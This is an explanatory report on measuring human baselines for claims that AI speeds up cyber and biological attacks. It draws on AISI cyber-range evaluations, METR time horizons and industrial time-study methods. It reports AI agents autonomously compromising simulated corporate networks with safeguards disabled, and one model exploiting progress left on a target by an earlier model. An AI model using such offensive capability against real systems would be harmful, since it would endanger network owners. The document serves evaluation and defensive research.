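# How to construct human baselines for claims that AI speeds up cyber and biological attack work

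## What it means to say that AI speeds up an attack

A claim that AI speeds up an attack compares how long a piece of attack work takes with AI to how long it takes people without AI. The work might be breaking into a computer network or completing a step towards a biological weapon. Someone has to measure, choose or guess the human time, which evaluators call a human baseline. They use this term for any measured or estimated human performance that they compare with an AI result. The speed ratio is the human time divided by the AI time, for the same work done to the same standard.

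In September 2026, threat researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks made a claim of this kind. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) described an intrusion that took an attacker's AI agents less than 10 hours and said it would take human teams about two weeks.

That ratio is meaningful only if both figures cover the same work, stop at the same point and count time in the same way. Two weeks could mean fourteen calendar days or ten working days, for one team or for several working at once. A human attacker directed the agents, so that person's hours have to be counted too. The two-week figure could come from timed exercises, records of past jobs or an experienced guess, and these sources deserve different amounts of trust.

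### Three different comparisons

"AI speeds up attacks" can mean that AI working alone is faster than people working alone, that people with AI are faster than people without it, or that attacks are faster now than they were some years ago. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Evaluators usually compare AI alone with people alone in an artificial setting. In a capture the flag exercise (CTF), solving a security puzzle reveals a secret string, so evaluators can tell whether and when the solver finished. A cyber range is a simulated network where a person or an AI system can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds both kinds of test. One of the ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack.

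AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Calculating a speed ratio requires a human time for the same network under the same conditions. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, which people would need too. A fair comparison would also match the quickest of 12 AI runs with the quickest of 12 human runs rather than with a human average.

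Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve, measured by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. This is different from how well the AI system performs on its own. A system that fails on its own may still help a person a great deal, and a person may work more slowly with a system that is fast on its own if they have to check and repair its work.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the times of one novice, who worked through several CTF tasks with an AI framework, with those of people at levels from beginner to expert. On one task the novice needed 7 hours, while beginners averaged 3 hours and the whole group averaged under 2. The framework could not operate a debugger correctly, so the novice had to do part of the work by hand. On two other tasks the novice did about as well as the average. One person is very little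 evidence, and measuring uplift would also require a group of similar novices working without AI.

Incident records let researchers compare recent attacks with earlier ones. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites industry figures in which the mean time to exfiltrate, roughly how long attackers take to get data out of a network, fell from nine days in 2021 to about two days in 2024. AI may have contributed to the fall, but so may better ordinary tools, easier targets, different gangs, or a change in which victims called for help.

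Dwell time, another common measure, is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before somebody detects the intrusion, so it depends on defenders as well as attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reproduces figures from the security company Mandiant in which about 42% of intrusions had a dwell time of a week or less, and about 12% had one of more than six months. If short dwell times become more common next year, the cause could be faster attackers or quicker detection.

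Comparing a simulation with real incidents can produce a very large speedup ratio. The same survey mentions a simulation in which AI agents completed every stage of a ransomware attack in about 25 minutes. Dividing the nine-day average for real incidents by 25 minutes gives a ratio above 500, but the average includes time when attackers slept, waited and ran into defences. Real incidents also vary widely, and in many of them attackers had the data out in less than an hour.

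### Elapsed time, person-hours and output

Even with the comparison settled, "faster" can mean less elapsed time, fewer person-hours, or more output per unit of time. Elapsed time runs from the start of a task to its accepted completion, including pauses. Person-hours are the total working time of everyone involved, including anyone who supervises or checks an AI. Output per unit of time counts something the worker produces, such as commands per minute or weaknesses found per day.

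*Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on what AI agents could do for computer security, treats human effort and delay as separate obstacles. Some security work takes more effort than it is worth, while other work, such as repairing a system during an attack, must be done faster than people can do it.

An invented example shows how much the quantities can differ. Two testers start probing a client's network at 9:00 on Monday. They work for a day and a half, then have to wait for an update that the client runs at 6:00 on Friday. They return at 9:00 that day and finish at 17:00. Another tester does the same job on an identical network with an AI agent, which is active for a total of 20 hours. The agent resumes as soon as the update ends, and the tester accepts the result at 11:00 on Friday, after working 10 hours over the week.

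| | Two testers | One tester with AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 104 hours | 98 hours | 1.06 |
| Person-hours | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Commands per hour of active time | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Active time here means the part of the elapsed time in which the testers or the agent are working on the task. A company could truthfully report any of the three ratios as the effect of AI. Elapsed time barely changes because most of it is waiting. The same is true of laboratory work, where people have to wait for cells to grow. Conversely, an agent that works through the night might cut a three-day job to one day, while people work as many hours checking its output as they used to work on the job itself.

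It is easy to leave out the time people spend checking and supervising the AI, and a claim that omits this time will overstate the saving in person-hours. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes people moving from doing security work to supervising AI that does it.

Output rates are probably the easiest of the three to collect, but they are easy to misread. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers used AI agents to break into organisations. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* reports their finding as one command every 1.4 seconds, against 23.9 seconds for a person, which is about 17 times the human rate. The same article gives a figure of more than 800 commands in 140 minutes, or roughly one every 10.5 seconds, which is only 2.3 times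 the human rate. Perhaps the shorter interval describes bursts and the longer one includes pauses, but the article presents them as the same thing.

Neither ratio measures how much sooner an intrusion ends. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation non-profit METR, reports that AI agents finish tasks faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. A high command count may therefore mean that an agent is struggling.

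### Why a time horizon is not a speed

The time horizon is the best-known measure of AI ability in units of human time. It is the task length, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Because it is given in minutes or hours, it is easy to mistake for a measure of speed.

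METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a human expert. The AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. AI systems tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the analysts fit a falling curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

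log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for a more capable system, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 6, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. At an 80% success rate the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon drops to about 24 minutes.

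Nguyen and Fithian state outright that they leave the AI's own running time out of this calculation. They use human time only as a scale of difficulty. Similarly, a cyclist can use a walking guidebook's three-hour estimate for a path to judge roughly how far it is, but not how long the ride will take.

AISI reports that in its cyber test set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This 16-minute horizon would be the same whether the model took two minutes or forty to complete such a task. The model's running time can affect the result only indirectly, when an attempt hits a limit on time or on the amount of text the model may process.

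A doubled time horizon does not mean that an AI works twice as fast, and it may not mean that the AI can do much harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer for people. METR does observe that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but this leaves out every task the agent failed. METR publishes no exact running times, because these vary with the agent's set-up and the company that runs the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* uses "time horizon" in an unrelated sense, to mean how long an attacker keeps pursuing a goal.

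### Who uses these claims

AI developers use such comparisons to set risk thresholds, the points at which a model calls for further precautions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold that is a speed ratio. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets it at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress in AI capabilities before AI contributed much to the research. This threshold concerns AI research rather than attacks, and it compares the current rate with a past one. The policy also requires that the acceleration plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more computing power or other inputs. Anyone who compares attacks across years needs a similar condition.

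For attack work, uplift is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The developer wants to know how much the model would help people who would otherwise fail or take far longer, and that will differ between a lone novice and an experienced team.

Governments want to know how quickly AI capability is changing and whether the change has reached real victims. AISI's tests mostly measure capability, and its results inform the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it, with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies's *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The evidence behind that advice came from AI working alone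 on a simulated network.

In September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in real attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. A rise in the number of attacks does not measure how long each one takes. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), lists speed separately from scale when it judges it highly likely that AI will increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actors.

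A company's security team cares most about the elapsed time from first entry to damage on real, defended networks, because that is how long the team has to notice and respond. Whether the attacker spent four person-hours or forty makes no difference to the team during a single intrusion, but it probably matters over a year, because attackers who need less labour for each attack can carry out more of them.

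### From a claim to a baseline

Building a human baseline for one of these decisions takes seven steps. The order matters, because each choice limits the ones after it.

1. State the claim, including the comparison, the quantity and the decision it is meant to inform.
2. Choose tasks that resemble the attack work in the claim, and fix in advance what counts as finished.
3. Choose people whose skills match those in the claim. An expert's time is the wrong baseline for a claim about novices.
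4. Time them, and keep the records of those who gave up or ran out of time.
5. Adjust the figures so that the human and AI times cover the same work under the same conditions. Industrial engineers make corrections of their own when they turn observed times into a standard time, the time a qualified worker needs at a normal pace.
6. Calculate the ratio and its margin of error.
7. Word the result so that a reader can tell who or what was faster, at which work, and by which measure of time.

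## How industrial engineers set a standard time

Long before AI evaluators, factory managers needed reliable measures of how long tasks take people, to plan production, quote prices and set piece rates. Arthur Young & Company's *Manufacturing Work Measurement System Evaluation* (1987), a reference guide for the US Air Force, describes how their methods developed. At first managers guessed. Later they used records of past jobs, which are accurate but predict the next job's time only if products and conditions stay the same. Then they adopted time study, in which an analyst times a worker with a stopwatch and corrects the result.

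A standard time differs from an ordinary average because it is corrected for the worker's pace and for rest and delays. *Work Design and Measurement*, from the glossary of the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), calls a standard time set in this way a "should-take" time. It contrasts this with a "did-take" time, which comes from past records with no correction for pace. A security company's records of how long its testers spent on earlier jobs would give a did-take time.

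### The steps of a time study

Suppose a factory wants a standard time for assembling a desk lamp. The analyst first sets the method, which covers the bench layout, the tools and the order of the tasks. If two workers assembled the lamp in different ways, their times would be for different jobs. According to *Chapter Introduction*, which opens the work measurement chapter of a guide for US government contract negotiators, analysts should settle on the best method before they time anyone.

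Next the analyst chooses a qualified worker, who should know the tasks, have experience of the method and be comfortable being timed. Experience does not guarantee speed. *The Standard Data and their Limitations* (Deschênes, 1957) describes a precision finishing job on aircraft parts in which unskilled women took about 40% less time per part than skilled men, and 94% of the women's parts were good, compared with 81% of the men's. The women had been told to keep a dial between two marks, but not how fine the tolerance was. The wording of the instructions is evidently part of the method.

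The analyst then splits the job into elements, short pieces of work that begin and end with something an observer can see, such as a hand letting go of a screwdriver. *The Principles of Work Study*, an article in a journal for cosmetic chemists, recommends elements of 5 to 20 seconds and uses a laboratory titration as its example. With clear end points, the analyst can spot a dropped screw or an extra step and can judge the worker's pace separately for each element.

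After timing many complete cycles, the analyst takes the average, say 12.0 minutes. The worker seemed about 10% quicker than normal, so the analyst gives a performance rating of 110% and calculates the normal time:

normal time = observed time × performance rating = 12.0 × 1.10 = 13.2 minutes

The normal time is longer than the observed time because somebody working at a normal pace would need longer than this quick worker did.

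Finally, the analyst adds allowances for personal needs, fatigue and unavoidable delay. An allowance of 15% can mean 15% of the normal time or 15% of the shift, and the two give different answers:

standard time, allowance taken on normal time = 13.2 × 1.15 = 15.2 minutes

standard time, allowance taken on the shift = 13.2 ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 15.5 minutes

Deschênes multiplies normal time by one plus the allowance, while *Chapter Introduction* divides it by one minus the allowance. *Choosing The Right Performance Rating Method*, a review by Ahmad, Abu Bakar and colleagues (2026) of how analysts judge pace, also divides. With a 15% allowance, a worker who exactly meets the standard in a 480-minute shift has 72 minutes away from the task if the analyst divided and about 63 if the analyst multiplied. The gap grows with the allowance. At 40%, the same normal time gives a standard time of 22.0 minutes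 by division and 18.5 by multiplication.

Analysts usually build the percentage from tables. The tables in *Chapter Introduction* give 4.2% for two ten-minute breaks in an eight-hour day, 1% for sitting, 8% for deep concentration and 1% for the delays of an isolated job. Somebody doing demanding desk work in an ordinary office would therefore get 14.2%, close to the 15% that the guide gives as typical. A laboratory worker might get another 5% for a filter mask and 4% for a super-clean room.

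The tables are less exact than they look. *Une critique de la rémunération selon le rendement (II)* (Deschênes, 1959), a critique of payment by results, cites a 1928 study in which fatigue allowances ranged from zero to 65%. It also cites a 1950 survey by the American engineer Marvin Mundel, who found that the maximum allowance for personal needs was 4% under one system and 50% under another. Adding a 65% allowance to the lamp's normal time would give a standard time of 21.8 minutes instead of 15.2.

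### How many cycles to time

No two cycles take exactly the same time, so the average of a few cycles may be some way from the long-run average. The number of cycles an analyst needs depends on how much the times vary and how exact the average has to be:

n = (z·s / (k·mean))²

Here n is the number of cycles, s is the standard deviation of the cycle times and k is the margin of error as a fraction of the mean. The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Analysts rarely know s in advance, so they time a first batch of cycles, estimate s from it and calculate how many more they need.

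If the lamp's mean time is 12 minutes and the standard deviation is 3, a margin of ±5% at 95% confidence requires (1.96 × 3 / 0.6)² = 96.04, which rounds up to 97 cycles, or about 19 hours of observation. A looser target of ±10% at 90% confidence, where z is 1.645, requires 17 cycles.

Problem-solving times can vary far more. One person may see the answer in minutes while another spends a day on a wrong idea, so the standard deviation may be as large as the mean. The two then cancel in the formula, leaving (1.96 / 0.05)², or 1,537 attempts for ±5% at 95% confidence. With ten attempts, the margin is roughly ±62%. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and a few very long times can easily distort a small sample.

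The formula also accounts only for random variation between cycles. If the analyst misjudges the worker's pace by 10%, timing more cycles will not remove the error.

### Rating the pace

Analysts rate pace because workers differ in speed, and because workers under observation may have reasons to go slowly. According to Deschênes, the accepted ratio between the fastest and slowest workers in American factories is about two to one. When pay per piece depends on the standard time, a worker who looks slow during the study gets an easier target afterwards. *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (Joiner and Kennedy, 1942), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, lists strikes, limits on output and refusals to work with "pace-setters" among workers' responses to incentive pay.

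Speed rating is the simplest method. The analyst compares the worker's pace with a mental picture of normal pace, which counts as 100%. Some analysts base that picture on an everyday benchmark, such as dealing 52 cards into four piles in half a minute or walking at three miles an hour.

Engineers at the Westinghouse Electric Corporation developed a more elaborate system in 1927. The analyst grades four factors, looks up the number for each grade in a table and adds the total to 1. Ahmad and colleagues reproduce the table, in which an average grade scores zero for every factor.

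| Factor | What the analyst judges | Highest score | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Proficiency at the task | +0.15 | −0.22 |
| Effort | Physical or mental exertion | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Conditions | Surroundings and equipment | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| Consistency | Steadiness of pace | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The lamp assembler's 110% rating could come from good skill (+0.06), good effort (+0.02), good conditions (+0.02) and average consistency (0). Ratings can only range from 50% to 138%, so the system cannot correct for a worker who is five times as fast as normal. Differences of that size are rare in repetitive manual work but quite possible in puzzle solving.

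Mundel tried to make rating more objective by separating pace from difficulty. The analyst compares the worker's pace with a film of one simple task, the same film for every job, and then multiplies the result by a factor for the job's difficulty. In the published tables, using both hands at once for the same work adds 18% and handling fragile material adds 5%. A worker who appears to work at 90% of the film's pace on a job with both difficulties gets a rating of 0.90 × 1.23, or about 111%.

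Films are also the usual way to train raters. Trainees watch workers whose pace the instructors have already rated, write down their own ratings and compare the two sets. Such training can make ratings more accurate and more consistent between raters, as Ahmad and colleagues report, but it cannot establish that the instructors' idea of 100% was right.

### How far raters disagree

The published figures on rating error are weaker than one would expect after a century of practice. Deschênes quotes Mundel's summary of experiments in which the smallest change in pace that observers could usually detect was about 6%. A rater who cannot distinguish 104% from 110% cannot tell whether the normal time for the lamp is 12.5 or 13.2 minutes. Raters could disagree with each other by considerably more, since each has a different mental picture of normal pace.

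Practitioners in the 1950s said their finished standard times were within 7% to 10% of the true value, and some said 5%. Deschênes names no experiment behind these figures and doubts that anyone could do better than 5%. Ahmad and colleagues grade agreement between raters as low for uncalibrated speed rating and moderate for the Westinghouse system, but they give no measurements.

Raters' skill also seems to transfer poorly from one job to another. The engineer Robert Morrow, whom Deschênes quotes, wrote that an observer expert at rating one kind of metal buffing might be lost when rating another. The observer would at first think everybody was working very fast, because the new movements did not match the remembered ones.

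Researchers have measured stopwatch errors much more thoroughly. *Accuracy of Timing in Some Time Study Methods* (Pehkonen, 1978) used an electronic simulator to test how accurately people timed short work elements. Over about 63,000 timings, the average deviation was half a second, or 6.4%. Relative accuracy fell sharply for elements shorter than about 9 to 12 seconds, which is a reason to avoid the shorter elements in the 5-to-20-second range.

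Pehkonen also gives a formula for combining a timing error p₁ with a rating error p₂, provided that the two are independent:

p = √(p₁² + p₂²)

A timing error of 6.4% and a rating error of 6% combine to about 8.8% for one element. Over four equally long elements with independent errors, the error in the total would fall to about 4.4%, because some errors cancel out. But a rater who always sees workers as faster than they are makes the same error in every element, so that error doesn't cancel out.

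### Predetermined times and work sampling

The trade journal *Time and Motion Study Volume 4 Issue 8* (1955) called the personal evaluation of performance "the fundamental weakness of time study" and raised the possibility that predetermined motion times would end disputes over it. Predetermined motion times are published times for basic movements such as reaching, grasping, moving and releasing. The analyst breaks the job down into these movements, looks up the time for each and adds them up. The best-known system is Methods-Time Measurement (MTM), whose unit is a hundred-thousandth of an hour, or 0.036 seconds.

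Analysts who use MTM do not rate workers' pace, because its developers already adjusted the times in its tables to a normal pace. Analysts can also set a standard for a job that nobody has done yet, which is impossible with a stopwatch. But the times still depend on the developers' judgement of normal pace when they filmed and rated the original workers.

A comparison between systems shows how much that judgement matters. Arthur Young & Company assumed that MTM-1, the most detailed version of MTM, was accurate within ±5% at 95% confidence and compared the other systems with it. Most came within about 7% of MTM-1, but times from a rival system, Work-Factor, were 18.75% shorter on average. A human baseline of 100 minutes under MTM-1 would therefore be about 81 minutes under Work-Factor, and a speed ratio of 10 would fall to 8.1 without any change in the AI. The companies that sold the systems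 supplied the data for these comparisons, and for most systems the original measurements of individual movements were lost or not available to the reviewers.

A deeper problem is that the time for a movement depends on what comes before and after it. Deschênes describes an inspector who picked up a part, measured it with a gauge and put it down. When the factory loosened the tolerance, the measuring got quicker, but the time to pick up and position the part also fell, from 0.55 to 0.40 seconds, although that movement was supposedly the same.

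In an experiment by Mundel and Ralph Barnes, workers moved washers between two small tables. One worker grasped the washer in a third of the time another took, but took slightly longer to finish the full cycle (0.96 seconds, compared with 0.94). A single listed time for grasping would not describe either worker well, even though their total times were nearly the same, so times for whole jobs may be more reliable than times for their parts.

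In work sampling, an observer checks at random moments over days or weeks and notes what each worker is doing, ignoring individual movements. The share of observations in which people are doing a task is an estimate of the share of time they spend on it. If a technician is testing samples in 30% of the observations during a 40-hour week, and tests 24 samples that week, each sample takes about 0.30 × 40 ÷ 24 = 0.5 hours.

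The number of observations n for a share p and a margin of error e is

n = z²·p(1 − p) / e²

An observer using work sampling needs 323 observations to estimate a 30% share of time to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The method suits irregular work and disturbs people less than continuous timing. However, *Chapter Introduction* points out that analysts cannot use it alone to set an engineered standard, a should-take time based on a detailed study of the work. Work sampling measures how people spent their time, and they may have been using a poor method or working slowly.

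### Is normal pace measured or negotiated?

If "normal" is only a convention, a standard time is partly a decision about how hard people ought to work. William Gomberg, an engineer for the American garment workers' union, made this central to the union case. In *A Trade Union Analysis of Time Study* (1955), he worked out what a science of time study would require and compared industrial practice with it. He thought practice fell well short, and that unions and managements should therefore bargain over standards.

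The profession's own definitions partly support him. A chapter of the Society for the Advancement of Management defined normal as the "unstimulated" rate to expect from a fully qualified operator. Mundel started from the fastest pace that a suitable worker could keep up day after day without harm, and set the standard time at 130/100 of the time needed at that pace. The figure of 130 is a convention, and could have been 120 or 140. *The Principles of Work Study* puts normal pace at 60 on its scale and calls it the lowest rate of working that management will accept. In IISE's glossary, the "acceptable productivity level" is a pace that management sets alone or with labour, and an allowance may be calculated, set arbitrarily or negotiated.

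In his 1952 book on work measurement, the engineer Adam Abruzzi attacked the claim to accuracy. Mundel had proposed that union and management together choose the film that defined standard pace. Abruzzi's answer to such arguments, quoted by Deschênes, was that repeating a procedure that is not objective does not make it more accurate. This is correct for an error that all the raters share, but too strong for random disagreement, since the average of ten independent ratings will usually vary less than a single rating.

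Abruzzi also ran statistical tests on factory work done by ordinary employees and found that the elements of a job were not independent. After a long delay in one part of a cycle, workers tended to speed up in a later part. They also differed in how they did particular elements, and many sometimes added extra ones. A rating based on a few elements could therefore misrepresent the whole job.

Engineers had several replies:

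- Practice works. Pehkonen cites a series of studies in support of the view that systematic, continuous training makes ratings accurate enough, provided that the method and conditions are well defined and stay the same.
- Predetermined times take the judgement of pace away from the shop floor, so that a manager cannot alter it for one unpopular worker.
- A convention can still be useful if everybody applies it consistently. Even Deschênes, who doubts that a precise standard time is possible, concludes that standard times are the best tool available for planning capacity, balancing production lines and estimating costs.

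How accurate a standard time needs to be depends on its use. An error of a few per cent hardly matters for planning next month's production, but it matters to a worker on piece rates. In Deschênes's example, a worker who earns $2.00 an hour loses 14 cents on every job if the standard is 60 minutes when it should be 64.2, and he remarks that workers have gone on strike for less. A 7% error in the human time is trivial for a claim that AI is 50 times faster, but it could account for most of the effect in a claim that people are 10% faster with AI.

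The critics seem to be right that normal pace is a convention, though it may still be a useful one, as the engineers argue. When an evaluator adjusts a human time to a normal pace, the speed ratio depends partly on that convention, so the evaluator needs to publish the unadjusted time too.

### A military standard for time standards

The US Air Force wanted its contractors to prove that their labour estimates were based on measurement. MIL-STD-1567A, dated 11 March 1983, applied to large defence contracts, including production worth more than $20 million a year. It divided time standards into two grades according to how the contractor produced them.

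Arthur Young & Company reprint its text. A Type I standard, also called an engineered standard, had to be accurate within ±10% with at least 90% confidence for each operation. The contractor could combine very short operations into blocks of about half an hour to reach that accuracy. At least 90% of the normal time had to come from a recognised technique such as time study or predetermined times. The contractor also had to keep records of the method, the observed or predetermined times, the rating and the calculation of allowances. Every other standard, including estimates and figures from past jobs, was Type II.

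Contractors could begin with Type II standards, but they had to schedule replacing them with Type I standards until Type I covered 80% of hands-on production hours. This let contractors use rough figures, which are often better than none, while keeping them distinct from measured ones. Evaluators could likewise label each human baseline time as measured, taken from records or estimated.

The accuracy rule was less demanding than it sounds. For the lamp, 17 cycles would satisfy the sampling formula at ±10% and 90% confidence. Contractors had to use a recognised rating technique, but a rater can follow one faithfully and still misjudge the worker's pace. Similarly, Arthur Young & Company write that the accuracy of a finished standard based on predetermined times depends directly on the person who applies the system.

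The Department of Defense cancelled its work measurement standard in February 1995, according to *MIL STD- Work Measurement (notice of cancellation)* (1995), and did not replace it.

Even a good standard may differ a lot from the time people actually take. *Chapter Introduction* describes a task with a standard time of 1.5 hours that workers took 300 hours to complete 100 times. The ratio of actual to standard hours, called the realization factor, is 2. Such gaps arise for reasons that include missing parts, design errors and workers who are still learning. If AI did the task in 15 minutes, it would be correct to report a speed ratio of 6 against the standard time, which assumes an efficient factory, or 12 against the time workers took in the factory as it is.

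### What carries over to investigative work

Attack work is very different from assembling lamps, because a person trying to get into an unfamiliar network does each job once and spends most of it working out what to do. Time study was never intended for this kind of work. *Chapter Introduction* recommends labour standards only for tasks that people repeat over a long period, because setting them is so expensive. MIL-STD-1567A excluded contracts for research and studies. Several parts of the procedure are still useful.

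Evaluators can also fix the method, as industrial engineers do, but they have to fix different things. Telling a tester which weakness to use and in what order to proceed would remove the hardest part of the work. Evaluators can instead fix the starting information, the tools, the rules about outside help and the result the tester must produce. Routine laboratory work is closer to factory work because a technician who follows a written procedure already has a set method.

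Clear end points matter at least as much in this work as they do in a factory. If one tester stops on gaining access and another goes on to confirm it and write it up, their times may differ by an hour, whereas an average stopwatch error of half a second makes no difference to a three-hour task. A CTF task ends when the tester finds a secret string, and other work needs an end point that is as easy to observe.

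The idea of a qualified worker also applies to human baselines. Evaluators should report participants' training, experience and familiarity with the type of task, since people get faster with practice. As the aircraft-parts example suggests, they should also publish the exact instructions they gave participants.

Allowances should be reported separately from the measured work. If an evaluator reports 6 hours of active time and 2 hours of breaks, readers can calculate a ratio with or without the breaks. They cannot do this if the report gives only 8 hours, or 6 hours plus an unexplained 15%. Work sampling, which means noting what the person is doing at random times, can show how a long task divides into active work, waiting and rest.

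Industrial engineers can time a worker repeating the same job, but this does not work well for puzzles, because a person who has solved one knows the answer and a second attempt mostly measures memory. To get another timing, evaluators need a new person or a new task of similar difficulty, and differences between people or tasks then add to the spread. The cycle-count formula still works if the attempts are independent, but the spread may be too large for evaluators to get a precise average.

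An observer also cannot see the pace of investigative work. A tester who sits still may be closer to solving the problem than one who types quickly, so anyone who rated either of them at 80% would be guessing. Ahmad and colleagues warn that in mentally demanding work, slowness may come from the task and not from a lack of effort. Whether to adjust human times at all in AI studies is a separate question, which belongs with the other corrections that put people and AI on equal terms.

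Researchers in some fields have worked without rating for decades. Pehkonen reports that Scandinavian researchers made little use of it in farming and forestry, where jobs and conditions vary more than in a factory. Finland's time standards for farm work used plain averages of the observed times. These averages reflect the skills and pace of the workers observed, so they apply only to similar workers.

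## Choosing the tasks

How long a person takes depends on the task as well as on the person. An evaluator therefore has to define each task precisely enough that people and AI systems do the same work, and then choose a set of tasks that resembles the operation the claim describes.

### Defining a single task

A task definition fixes the starting state, the information given, the tools, the end point and the success test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how AISI set these for its Zero Energy range. The models started on a computer with standard security tools and a connection to the simulated company's network, but no login details. AISI told them only the objective. They could build or repair their own tools. They had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines, which they proved by recovering a stored secret belonging to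 the administrator's account.

A task's actual starting state can differ from the planned one. A set-up error in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours may therefore cover a shorter job than the one AISI designed.

The starting state also has to be the same for every attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using progress an earlier model had left behind on the target. Restoring every machine between attempts prevents this, but it may not be enough. Prinos and Brush (2026) write in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that leading commercial detection products now contain AI components that make their own decisions, so two attempts a week apart could meet different defences. Evaluators can alternate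 human and AI attempts over the same period, which at least spreads these differences across both groups.

The information participants are given changes the task as much as the target does. In 600 runs of AI systems on security tasks, *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) found much better results when the systems could see inside the target than when they saw it only from outside. Hints have less predictable effects. Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested older models on *Cybench*, a set of 40 CTF tasks from four competitions, with and without a series of guiding questions. GPT-4o solved five tasks without the questions and seven with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to six. The time taken by people who had hints therefore can't serve as a baseline for an AI that had none.

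The rule about outside help has to cover even help that looks trivial. The experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) were meant to run without people, but the agents occasionally paused for instructions and an operator had to send the word "continue". Without the operator, those runs might have stalled for hours.

The success test should end the timing at the same event for the human and the AI. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, counted a CTF task as solved if the secret string appeared in the model's command, the command's output or the model's own text. That rule is reasonable for measuring capability, but it would favour the AI in a timing comparison, because a person in a competition has to notice the string and submit it. The test should also specify whether the attack must go unnoticed. In AISI's *Our evaluation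 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which used the institute's 32-step range, the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. A human tester who tried to avoid those alerts would need longer than one who was free to ignore them.

### Sampling from the whole operation

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest a method similar to the one statisticians use to measure inflation. Statisticians price a basket of goods that represents what households buy, and give more weight to the goods on which households spend more. An evaluator can likewise list the steps of an attack and give more weight to those that take people longer. Many evaluators instead start from whatever benchmark exists.

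To identify those steps, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how many days of work each phase of 13 major attacks would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI. The researchers converted the days to labour costs and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The last column of the table divides a sample of 40 tasks among the phases in proportion to their average shares of those resources.

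| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Tasks out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance (learning about the target) | 7 | 19.2% | 8 |
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% | 14 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% | 3 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to get in) | 4 | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% | 1 |
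| Command and control (directing the captured machines) | 3 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives (doing what the attacker came for) | 5 | 17.6% | 7 |

These weights are rough estimates, and they measure labour rather than elapsed time. The attacks were unusually damaging, and a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the share for actions on objectives from 11.0% to 17.6%. The experts read detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done in each phase, so their estimates may leave out much of the time the attackers spent working out what to do.

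Risk models are another source of steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to state espionage. It takes the steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, and keeps a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack.

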